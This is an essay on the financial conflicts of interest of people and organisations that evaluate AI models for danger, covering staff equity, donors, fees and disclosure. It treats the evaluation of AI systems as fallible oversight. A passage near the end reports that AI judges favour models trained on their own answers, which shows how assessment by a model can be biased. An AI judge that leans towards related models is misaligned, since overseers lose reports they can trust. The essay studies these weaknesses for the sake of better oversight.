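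When Anthropic listed in November 2026, its staff held equity worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* estimates that about 5,100 of the 5,300 employees held shares worth more than $1 million, 2,800 held more than $10 million, and nearly 600 held more than $100 million. A 10% fall in the share price would therefore cost more than half the staff over $1 million each. There are no separate figures for evaluators, but a typical holding seems to be several times the $3 million in the example above.

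Before the listing, staff also had an interest in it going ahead. NDTV Profit reported that employees earned most of their restricted stock units over four years of service, but the awards also depended on the offering taking place. A warning that postponed the offering would also have delayed those shares.

The listing has made it easier for employees to sell, but only gradually. According to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes results in early 2027. After that, most of them have to use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, often by at least 60 days. If the share price stayed the same, an evaluator with $10 million in shares who sold the maximum both times would still have $5.5 million.

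These plans should make it harder for employees to trade on inside information. An evaluator who discovers a danger can't quickly sell her shares before she reports it. But she also can't sell them to reduce her conflict of interest when she gets a difficult case. If her plan will sell $2 million in shares next month, she has an unusually strong reason to hope that any bad news comes out after the sale.

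A company could make these plans work almost like cash pay by having evaluators agree to sell each instalment of shares as soon as they receive it. The value of instalments they hadn't received yet would still depend on the share price, so the company would need to keep the waiting periods short. Selling is easier at a listed company, whose shares anyone can buy. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June 2026, but NPR reported that it had since delayed its plans.

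Anthropic accepts the principle that some people should judge its conduct without having a financial stake in the company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees who can elect most of its board as "financially disinterested". Anthropic hasn't applied the same principle to the employees who tell the board how dangerous a model is.

Anthropic reportedly tries to hire people who could accept losing the money. According to UA.News, interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote that he told the interviewer he wouldn't be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like this. Two former employees dispute that the company asks the question. Even if it does, the question is a weak test, because some applicants pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching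 and can guess what Anthropic wants to hear.

Anthropic also encourages staff to give shares away. Employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares to charity, and the company adds three times as much. Pledging may make them less interested in getting rich, but they still have a reason to care about the share price. If an evaluator pledges $1 million in shares and the company adds $3 million, a 10% fall in the share price before the charity can sell would cost it $400,000, which a generous evaluator might mind more than losing the money herself.

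### People who risked or gave up their equity

A company can also use equity to control what people say after they leave, as OpenAI's exit agreements showed in 2024. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and warned that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal the promise.

Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned that April and refused to sign. By his own account, he was risking equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox published the terms in May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he was embarrassed by them and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI dropped the threat, released most former employees from their promises, and told them it would not cancel their equity, so Kokotajlo seems to have kept his.

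The dispute is better evidence that pay can keep people silent than that it distorts their beliefs. Someone who signed could still think OpenAI was reckless, as long as he didn't say so in public. The dispute also gives a reason to pay in cash that doesn't depend on psychology, since a company can't easily threaten to take back salary that an employee has already spent. But OpenAI could have required the same promise in exchange for cash severance. A rule against such promises would solve the problem more directly than changing how companies pay.

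Jacob Coxon gave up unvested equity when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon's first shares would have vested two months later. He told her that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

The public seems to have treated his loss as the kind of costly signal that Greenblatt described. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* pointed out that most people who raise an alarm about their employer secure their money first, and argued that giving up money makes a warning harder to dismiss. His post on X had more than 115 million views by then. His claim would have been alarming even without the loss, so the loss may not explain much of the attention.

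Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right, since people also give up money for mistaken beliefs. Mills didn't report how much the shares were worth, and Coxon still had equity in OpenAI. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he said the cost had barely affected his decision. If so, other people should infer less from his sacrifice, as Greenblatt warned about evaluators who don't care about money.

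Coxon also wasn't an evaluator in the usual sense. He had spent three years training models and had moved to safety research a week before he left. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He warned about where the race between companies was heading, not that a particular model was too dangerous to release.

Some people who kept their jobs agreed with Coxon. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10% unless governments regulated AI more strictly or the companies slowed down together. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70%. Both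 presumably hold equity, so holding equity doesn't stop everyone from voicing such concerns.

But general warnings may cost a shareholder very little. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose existential risks, and they still bought $81.3 billion in shares. An evaluator who says next month's model must not be released is asking for a decision that could cost her colleagues millions of dollars each. Hubinger's willingness to discuss extinction in public doesn't show how he or anyone else would act in that position.

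We would expect to hear about Kokotajlo and Coxon whether equity silences hardly anyone or nearly everyone, so we can't use their cases to estimate how often it does. An evaluator who kept quiet to protect her shares wouldn't say so, and one who had talked herself into thinking the model was safe wouldn't know that her shares had influenced her. Researchers might learn more from when people speak out. If equity keeps employees quiet, public warnings from former staff should be more common just after a block of shares vests. But people often wait for their shares before leaving any job, so researchers would have to check whether those who leave with a warning wait longer than those who leave without one.

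## Could evaluators be assumed incorruptible?

Greenblatt's case for paying evaluators in shares depended on all of them being incorruptible altruists of high integrity. He wasn't confident that they were, so he recommended cash.

Whether evaluators could ever be incorruptible depends on what the word means. In the everyday sense, an evaluator is incorruptible if she won't trade her verdict for a reward, such as $500,000 to delete an alarming test result. A stricter sense also requires her to withstand pressure. If her manager mentions that the team's budget is under review, and a director phones her at home the night before the release, she needs courage as well as honesty to stand by her verdict. The strictest sense requires her to be free of biases she doesn't notice. Suppose nobody bribes or pressures her, but she owns shares, and they make her find the engineers' innocent explanation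 of a strange result slightly more convincing. She would not be incorruptible in this sense.

Integrity protects an evaluator fairly well against bribes and pressure, because she knows what she believes and can decide to say it. It protects her much less against bias she hasn't noticed. If Ruth, the shareholder who accepted the engineers' explanation too easily, asked herself whether she was being honest, she would correctly answer yes. Altruism doesn't solve the problem either. Someone who joined a company because she thinks the world is safer with that company in the lead has an unselfish reason to hope its next model is fit for release.

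### Seeing bias in other people

People tend to see bias in others more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 24 Stanford students to rate how strongly they and the average American showed each of eight biases, on a scale from 1 to 9. One of the eight was letting self-interest colour judgements about the greater good, which is close to what critics fear from AI evaluators. The students' mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. They rated themselves as less susceptible than the average American to each of the eight biases.

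Because Stanford students might really be less biased than the average American, the researchers asked 30 students in the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank but didn't disappear. The students rated their own bias at 5.05 on average and their classmates' at 5.85, although a class can't on average be less biased than itself. They claimed no such advantage in procrastinating, fearing public speaking or underestimating how long a job will take. People sooner or later notice these failings in themselves, so the blind spot seems to involve more than vanity.

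Pronin and colleagues also tested whether people recognise a bias just after showing it. They asked 91 students to rate themselves against other Stanford students on qualities such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. These 79 then read that most people do this, and said how an objective measure would rate them. Only 24% thought it would rate them less favourably than they had rated themselves, while 63% thought their ratings were accurate and 13% thought they had been too modest. Some were presumably right, since some students are better than average, but few suspected bias in their own ratings even after reading about it.

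One explanation, from Pronin (2007) in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, is that people look for bias in themselves by examining their own thoughts, but find nothing because bias tends to operate outside awareness. Ruth might never have thought about her shares while reading the test results, so searching her memory might reveal nothing. Imran, by contrast, would know that he had softened his report to win more work.

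People who evaluate AI tend to be clever and used to thinking about how reasoning goes wrong, but this may not protect them from the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, found no sign that cognitive ability or a reflective style of thinking reduces it. If anything, people with higher cognitive ability had a slightly larger blind spot. According to *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022), the 2012 study measured ability and thinking style using self-reported college entrance scores, a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers, and two questionnaires about thinking habits.

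*The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* corrects a journalist who concluded that clever people are more biased, pointing out that West and colleagues describe most biases as less common among people of higher ability. A clever evaluator who thinks she is less biased than most people may therefore be right. But West and colleagues also found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the classic biases, so admitting that you may be biased isn't much protection. Those biases are ordinary errors of reasoning, and owning a million dollars in shares may affect judgement differently.

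### Doctors and their gifts

The same pattern appears among professionals who receive gifts from companies. *Of principles and pens* (2001) reports a confidential survey of junior doctors in a university's internal medicine programme, which 105 of 117 completed. Of those who responded, 61% said that drug companies' promotions didn't influence what they prescribed, but only 16% believed that other doctors were similarly unaffected. At least 45% therefore considered themselves unaffected but didn't believe the same of other doctors.

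The survey didn't look at prescriptions, so it can't show whether these doctors were too generous to themselves or too hard on everyone else. It does show that people can act against their principles for very small rewards. Thirteen doctors thought it inappropriate to accept a conference lunch and eighteen thought the same about pens, yet all of them had accepted the gift they disapproved of. The doctors also paid more attention to a gift's cost than to whether it was educational, which makes sense if the danger is a bribe but less sense if it is an influence they don't notice.

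Similarly, the forensic experts described earlier thought their field was prone to bias, but most thought themselves fairly free of it. So a listener learns very little when an evaluator says that her shares don't affect her, because someone like Ruth would say this just as sincerely as an evaluator whose judgement is unaffected.

### One man's precautions

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the foundation Open Philanthropy, where he had studied AI risk for about seven years, to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. He explained his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He thought there was a double-digit probability that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan to prevent this. His new job wasn't mainly to assess risk, but he had thought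 hard about how working there might affect his judgement.

Carlsmith distinguished the risk that working at Anthropic would limit what he said from the risk that it would distort what he believed. To protect his freedom to speak, he had agreed terms with the company in advance. He needs its approval to publish anything specifically about his work there, but can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If he found he couldn't write what he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left or if the company's shares lost value.

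He had weaker safeguards against a gradual change in his beliefs. He had published his main views on AI before joining, and intended to keep talking to people who disagreed with his colleagues. Outsiders can compare his later views with the published ones, and if his estimate of the danger falls by half in three years, they can ask what changed it. But he reasonably refused to promise that he would never move closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might sometimes be right. If he did move closer, neither he nor his readers could easily tell whether he had learned something or had just drifted towards the views of the people around him.

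In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Scholl asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking equity. Carlsmith answered that the conflict of interest was real, and that it could both bias an evaluator's beliefs and make the best decision for a shareholder differ from the best decision for the world. He weighed this against the good he might do by donating the money, as well as freedom, security and his family. He decided to accept the equity for now and reconsider later. His candour doesn't remove the conflict, and giving up the shares may become harder as they become worth more.

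An Anthropic employee who holds equity in the company replied that when he argued internally for things that would cost it money, he didn't notice his shares influencing him. Someone objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. He agreed and said he was biased in many ways, by his friends, his secure and prestigious job and his wish not to hurt anyone's feelings, but that his equity contributed only a tiny part. He may be right about the proportions. In the E-Settle experiment, taking a side moved people's private estimates by millions of dollars, while commissions had no detectable further effect. But the only evidence he could offer about himself was introspection, and he said he didn't expect it to convince readers.

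### When disclosure makes advice worse

Organisations that can't or won't remove a conflict of interest often disclose it instead. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, sets out the conditions for disclosure to work. The listener must be able to estimate how much the interest has influenced the adviser, and must then correct for that influence. The disclosure itself must also cause no harm that the listener fails to correct.

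The influence is hard to estimate. Most people picture a conflicted adviser as someone who knowingly lies, so they underestimate the bias of a sincere one. Even the direction of the bias can be unclear. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay observed that many people dismiss AI companies' warnings about human extinction as advertising. If these people learned that an evaluator owned shares in an AI company, they might discount her warnings but not her reassurances. That would be the wrong correction if owning shares mainly discourages warnings.

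Correcting for the influence is hard too, because people struggle to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain describes an experiment in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the result as a year, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their guesses followed their phone numbers, even though these were obviously irrelevant. An evaluator's estimate of risk is far more relevant, so it is probably even harder to ignore.

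In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested the disclosure of conflicts of interest by having people guess how much money was in jars of coins. The guessers earned more for accuracy and had help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guess was high. When advisers disclosed this interest, their advice became more biased, and the guessers didn't discount it enough. Cain and colleagues argue that some advisers felt free to exaggerate because the guesser had been warned, an effect they call moral licensing, and that others exaggerated to offset the discounting they expected.

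An example with invented numbers shows how the two failures combine. Suppose an evaluator believes the chance of a serious accident is 10%. Without disclosure, she writes 8%, and readers believe her. With disclosure, she feels that readers can correct for her bias themselves, and writes 4%. Readers now trust her less and raise the figure by half, to 6%, which is further from what she believes than the 8% they would have accepted without disclosure.

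Moral licensing bears on incorruptibility because it could make honest evaluators less honest. An evaluator who lists her shares at the start of a report might feel that she has done her duty and be less strict with herself in the rest of it. *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, reports a related effect on people who receive advice. They trust it less after the adviser discloses a conflict of interest, but feel more pressure to follow it. A director who rejects a reassuring report just after hearing about the evaluator's shares may seem to be accusing her of dishonesty.

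Later results are mixed. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested strategic exaggeration and moral licensing further, and again describe both as ways disclosure can make advice more biased. Other laboratory experiments found that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduced the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the favourable results apply to places like hospitals, because disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically clear. Cain has defended this position since his dissertation, so he is hardly neutral, but his point about realism is a good one. AI evaluators mostly work with ambiguous results, and few readers could tell a lie about them from an honest opinion.

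Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, describe a Massachusetts disclosure law that reduced prescriptions and a federal law that had little effect on average payments to doctors. They also suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients and care about their reputations. Such competition would help little in AI evaluation if the client is the company being judged.

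Disclosing ties is still worthwhile. The earlier examples of METR staff with friends or job prospects at AI companies are known because METR disclosed them, which let critics examine them. But disclosure is much more useful to a researcher looking for patterns across many reports than to someone with one report and a few days to decide whether to release a model.

### The price of honesty

Economists who study law enforcement usually assume the opposite of Greenblatt's condition. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), Gary Becker and George Stigler assumed that inspectors and police officers would take bribes if it paid them to. They proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that anyone dismissed for corruption would lose a lot.

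The same reasoning shows how much extra pay would keep an AI evaluator honest. Suppose she gains *b* if she suppresses a finding and isn't caught. If she is caught, which happens with probability *p*, she gains nothing and loses her job. Let *R* be the premium, the total amount the job pays her over its remaining years beyond what she could earn elsewhere.

If she reports the finding, she keeps *R*. If she suppresses it, she has a chance of 1 − *p* of keeping *R* and gaining *b* as well, which is worth (1 − *p*)(*R* + *b*) on average. Honesty pays at least as well when *R* ≥ (1 − *p*)(*R* + *b*), which simplifies to:

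*R* ≥ *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*

A realistic value for *b* might be $1 million, which is what an evaluator with $10 million in shares would save by preventing a 10% fall in the price. The premium she needs then depends on the chance of detection:

| Chance that someone detects the suppression | Premium needed to make honesty pay |
|---|---|
| 50% | $1 million |
| 20% | $4 million |
| 5% | $19 million |
| 1% | $99 million |

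The chance of detection is probably low, because it is hard to prove that a report was deliberately softened. It is far cheaper to reduce *b*, the evaluator's gain from suppressing the finding. If the company exchanges her $10 million in shares for $10 million in cash, suppressing the finding no longer protects the value of her shares, and the premium needed to offset that gain falls from $4 million or $19 million to zero. She might still want to please her manager, but that was also true when she held shares.

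Becker and Stigler's remedy has another weakness when the assessed company pays the premium. They had in mind an employer that wants honest inspectors, whereas an AI company may prefer not to hear about a danger. Suppose the evaluator also has a chance *q* of losing her job for reporting the finding. The condition becomes *R*(*p* − *q*) ≥ *b*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 20% and *q* is 10%, the premium has to be $8 million instead of $4 million. If *q* is 20% or more, no premium is large enough, because she is at least as likely to lose her job for honesty as for dishonesty, and a higher premium gives her more to lose by reporting.

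The formula also doesn't apply to unnoticed bias. It describes someone who compares the reward for reporting a finding with the reward for suppressing it. Ruth doesn't make that comparison, because she thinks there is nothing alarming to report. A bigger premium for honesty wouldn't change her verdict, since she already considers herself honest. An investigator wouldn't find a suppressed opinion either, because she reported what she believed.

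A company could instead penalise evaluators for being wrong, whatever their motives. That might make Ruth more careful, but someone would have to establish later whether the model was dangerous. The penalty might also have limited effect, because the E-Settle advisers stayed partisan in their private estimates even when rewarded for accuracy. Replacing Ruth's shares with cash would help more directly, because the shares bias her. The case for cash is therefore strong whether evaluators are honest or not.

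### What distrust costs

Some people turn down money. Kokotajlo risked his equity in OpenAI and Coxon gave up unvested shares in Anthropic, so it would be wrong to design a system as if everyone would give in for enough money. These cases are good evidence that people can refuse money and withstand pressure, but not that such people are free of unnoticed bias.

Treating every evaluator as a suspect may drive away the people a company most needs. Much of a good evaluator's work is voluntary, such as running an extra test or mentioning a doubt she can't yet prove. If the company reads her messages and makes her account for every lunch, she may do only what her contract requires, or leave. Large premiums for honesty could also attract the wrong people, since an extra $4 million will appeal especially to applicants motivated by money.

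Carlsmith raised a related worry in his reply to Scholl. If safety staff gave up equity and got nothing in return, their jobs would become less attractive than jobs making AI more capable. Good researchers who care somewhat about safety but also about money might then choose capabilities work. This is a strong objection to asking evaluators to take a pay cut, but not to Scholl's proposal, which would replace the shares with cash.

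Another commenter asked whether someone whose judgement could be swayed by equity was right for the job. The reply was that the danger is rarely obvious in any given case, and that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous. Society therefore prefers that powerful people not have extreme conflicts of interest. This seems the better view because, although choosing honest people is sensible, nobody knows how to choose people without unnoticed bias, and the candidates can't tell whether they have it.

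A rule can also apply to a role without accusing the person who holds it. Banning evaluators from owning shares in the companies they assess doesn't imply suspicion of any particular evaluator, whereas reading her messages does. There is some evidence that people would accept such rules. Most of the junior doctors thought that gifts didn't influence them, yet more than two-thirds agreed that hospitals could appropriately set rules about contact with drug companies. But answering a survey is easier than giving up shares, and there seem to be no figures on whether stricter rules drive AI evaluators away.

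### Keeping quiet to keep influence

Even an altruistic evaluator can have a reason to stay silent. Carlsmith suggested in a footnote that Anthropic should use its "crying danger" points wisely, since its warnings are unusually credible. He was talking about the company, not himself or its evaluators, but an evaluator could reason the same way about her standing with her colleagues and decide to save her influence for a more dangerous model.

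Suppose an evaluator thinks that this year's model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that raising the alarm would have a 40% chance of stopping it. An alarm would then lower this year's risk by 0.8 percentage points. She expects next year's model to have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. She thinks the company will be 60% likely to heed her then if she stays quiet now, but only 30% likely if an alarm now has made people see her as an alarmist. Raising the alarm this year would therefore add 3 percentage points to next year's risk, which is more than the 0.8 it would remove from this year's, so by her own estimates she should keep quiet.

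Whether she should speak up depends almost entirely on her guess about how her colleagues would react. If an alarm this year would lower the chance that they listen to her next year only from 60% to 55%, it would add half a percentage point to next year's risk, and she should speak up. She has little evidence for either figure. Silence also happens to protect her job, her friendships and perhaps her shares, and an ambiguous question like this leaves a lot of room for self-serving bias. She could make the same argument for silence next year, when an even more dangerous model may be on the way.

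Outsiders can't see this reasoning, so if they take her silence as a sign that this year's model is safe, she has misled them just as Imran did, though with a better motive. Greenblatt's condition asked for high integrity as well as altruism, and here the two conflict. An evaluator who cares only about consequences may distort the truth when she expects that to save lives, while one who always says what she believes may lose influence she could have used later. For someone whose job is to inform other people's decisions, honesty seems more important than altruism, because her reports are useful only if people can also rely on what her silence implies.

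### Would an AI judge be incorruptible?

An AI model used to assess other models would have no shares or promotion at stake, but it could still favour one side. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on answers written by larger ones, then used the larger models to judge the small ones' answers. They measured bias as the gap between a judge's win rate for the model trained on its own answers and the average win rate that two judges gave that model. Between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, the gap was 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were different models from the same series as those that wrote the training answers, and to 2.8% when they came from a different series in the same family. For GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 it was about zero, so the bias isn't universal. The judges were about as accurate as chance at recognising the models trained on their answers, which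 suggests that they weren't deliberately favouring them. In a separate test against human verdicts, changing the judge's instructions didn't reduce the bias, but adjusting its scores using extra examples cut it by more than half. These were models from 2024 judging the quality of answers rather than danger, so newer models that assess risk may behave differently. But the bias was larger on subjective questions than on those with a definite answer, as it seems to be in people, and if an assessed company used its own model as the judge, changing pay would not remove the conflict of interest.

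## Who pays outside evaluators, and what the payment rules require

Outside evaluators need money for staff and computing. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay and said the field needs a viable business model. The money can come from the assessed company, donors, investors, a government, or a levy on all large AI companies. Funders can usually stop paying, so an evaluator's independence depends partly on whether its funder would want to punish an unwelcome report.

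### Fees from the assessed company

An AI company that pays its evaluator can punish an unfavorable report by hiring someone else next time. Suppose an evaluation firm earns $10 million a year, including $4 million from one AI company. If warning about that company's new model makes the firm 25 percentage points more likely to lose the contract, the warning costs it an expected $1 million a year.

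Apollo Research bans pay that depends on an evaluation's result, so an unfavourable finding doesn't reduce its fee for that evaluation. But the client can still hire a different evaluator next time. Apollo has also received charitable grants, which make it easier to lose a client.

The largest fee-paid arrangement is probably the one between Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. That figure isn't Accenture's fee, but Accenture will presumably want to earn back its investment from AI developers.

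Anthropic pays Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic had proposed pooled or government funding in its Advanced AI Framework in June. Until such a system exists, Anthropic plans to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators.

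Accenture's deal with Anthropic is non-exclusive, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, so Accenture can do the same work for other AI developers. More clients would make it less dependent on Anthropic, but those developers could look at how it had treated Anthropic before hiring it.

Accenture also does other business with Anthropic, which may matter more than the fee. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture's evaluators called Claude dangerous, they could frighten away Accenture's own customers, even if Anthropic took the criticism well.

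Suppose Accenture earns $50 million a year from evaluating Claude and $500 million from helping other firms use it (both figures are invented). If raising an alarm about Claude cost Accenture 10% of the second business, it would lose $50 million a year, as much as if it lost the whole evaluation contract. Having a neutral fund pay for the evaluation would not remove that risk. A rule about the evaluator's other business would therefore do more to reduce the conflict of interest in this case than a rule about who pays the fee.

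Accenture also has some advantages as an evaluator. It is Anthropic's largest customer for a major product, so Anthropic can't easily bully it. Its clients would be angry if it concealed a fault that later damaged their businesses, so it has a good reason to catch failures of that kind. It has less reason to catch a rare catastrophe that would mostly harm people who aren't its clients, for much the same reason as an evaluator who owns shares.

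On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". As The Straits Times reported, they set three minimum conditions:

- AI companies at the frontier should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
- It should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

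Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* suggests that Accenture fails the second condition. The conditions allow ordinary fees, so a firm could meet all three and still rely on one AI company for most of its income.

### Donations, and donors with shares

METR takes no money from AI companies, and it carried out its recent evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide. Barnes wrote earlier in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from AI company employees, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping these donations below half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation that an employee of a leading AI company makes or directs.

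This rule may cost METR a lot, since many of Anthropic's staff are very rich on paper and some have pledged shares to charity. But METR doesn't appear to be short of money. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments from the previous six months. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* converts this into $142 million a year, which may be too high, since donors often commit money for several years at once. METR's supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

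Critics of METR object that some donors have a financial interest in Anthropic. The writer Kevin Bass made the best-known version of this claim in September 2026, and Protos, which did not check it, describes his argument roughly like this:

- Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has put Anthropic shares into his charitable foundation.
- His fortune supports Good Ventures, a foundation, and Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy.
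- These organisations support METR.
- METR therefore has a reason to protect Anthropic's value, which explains its curiously positive reviews.

Moskovitz says all his Anthropic shares are in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Forbes estimated the donated stake at up to 0.8% of the company, which would have been worth about $7.7 billion at Anthropic's valuation in May.

The link to METR is less clear. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears on METR's published list of supporters, but the list is incomplete and includes funds that pool money from many donors. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the Anthropic shares had not literally gone to his organisation.

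METR has a smaller link to Anthropic through Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the company. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists him as the source of a $548,000 grant to METR in 2025, most of it a pledge to match other donations. The grant is less than 1% of the amount METR announced in August 2026.

An evaluator may have only a small financial interest in an AI company's share price, even if its donor holds a very large stake in the company. Suppose a foundation has $7 billion in Anthropic shares and $10 billion in other assets. If a harsh report lowered Anthropic's share price by 10%, the foundation would lose $700 million, or about 4% of its assets. If it then cut all its grants by 4%, an evaluator with a $10 million grant would lose about $400,000, spread across the whole organisation. An Anthropic employee with $10 million in shares would personally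 lose $1 million.

The evaluator would be much worse off if the donor reacted to the report by cancelling the grant. Moskovitz wouldn't gain personally from protecting the shares, but a philanthropist might care a great deal about how much his foundation can give away. These incentives are a good reason to ask METR how much each donor gives and whether any has complained about a report, but they don't show that METR's staff were lenient with Anthropic. The staff's August finding about the company's warning threshold is hard to reconcile with Bass's account.

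Relying on one donor is probably more dangerous than having a few donors who own shares. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that measures AI progress and builds tests of what models can do. Its *Funders* page lists about $48 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022, around 95% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Of that, $22.7 million came in October 2026. Epoch would struggle to replace that money quickly, so its staff have much more reason than METR's to think about what one donor wants.

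Epoch also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks. It says any gains would give it more to spend when its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, since an AI boom would raise both the cost of Epoch's work and the value of its shares. The investments also give Epoch a stake in the industry it measures, though a stake spread over many companies gives it less reason to favour any one of them.

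### Gifts of computing

The free computing that AI companies give METR creates a different kind of dependence from a grant. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied who controlled the computing, data, funding and model access in twelve African AI evaluation projects. It counted a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but counted credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control.

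Some of the African teams designed their own tests but didn't control what they needed to run them, and the researchers rated none of these teams as more than partially independent. Twelve projects are too few to show how common the problem is, and most were about languages and local uses rather than catastrophic risk. But the distinction between designing tests and controlling the means to run them applies to METR too. If a company stopped giving METR free credits, METR could use donations to pay for the company's public models, but it would still need the company's permission to test unreleased ones.

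### A benchmark with an undisclosed sponsor

OpenAI paid Epoch to develop FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems. Epoch made the funding public only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. After complaints, Epoch acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch also acknowledged that it should have pushed harder for permission to disclose the partnership earlier.

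None of this shows that the o3 score was wrong. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch was keeping some back to check. But many people who heard about the score had no reason to ask whether OpenAI had seen the questions, because Epoch's agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from telling them. An evaluator's general commitment to openness is therefore of limited use if the evaluator can sign a contract that overrides it.

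Epoch now promises to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. It lists three jobs for OpenAI, including an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026, as well as work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. When choosing partners, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It uses any profit to support its public research. An AI company that pays for a test still has some influence over which tests exist, even with these sensible precautions.

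### Investors

Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, gets much of its money from investors. In April 2025 it raised $50 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which has also invested in Anthropic. Anthropic also invested in the round.

Investors can affect an evaluator's judgement without interfering with any particular report. They expect the evaluator to grow, and its most obvious customers are the AI companies it might assess. An investor who also owns shares in one of those companies may care much more about that company than about the evaluator. Suppose a fund has $1 billion in an AI company and $50 million in the firm that evaluates it. A 10% fall in the AI company's value would cost the fund $100 million, twice what it would lose if the evaluator went bankrupt.

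Anthropic owns part of Goodfire, which could give Goodfire a reason to be too lenient if it assessed Anthropic and too harsh if it assessed a competitor such as OpenAI. The September letter would rule out evaluators that AI companies own or govern, but a small shareholding might not count as ownership. A rule meant to cover small shareholdings would need to set a maximum stake and specify whether it also applies to shared investors.

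### Government budgets and a common fund

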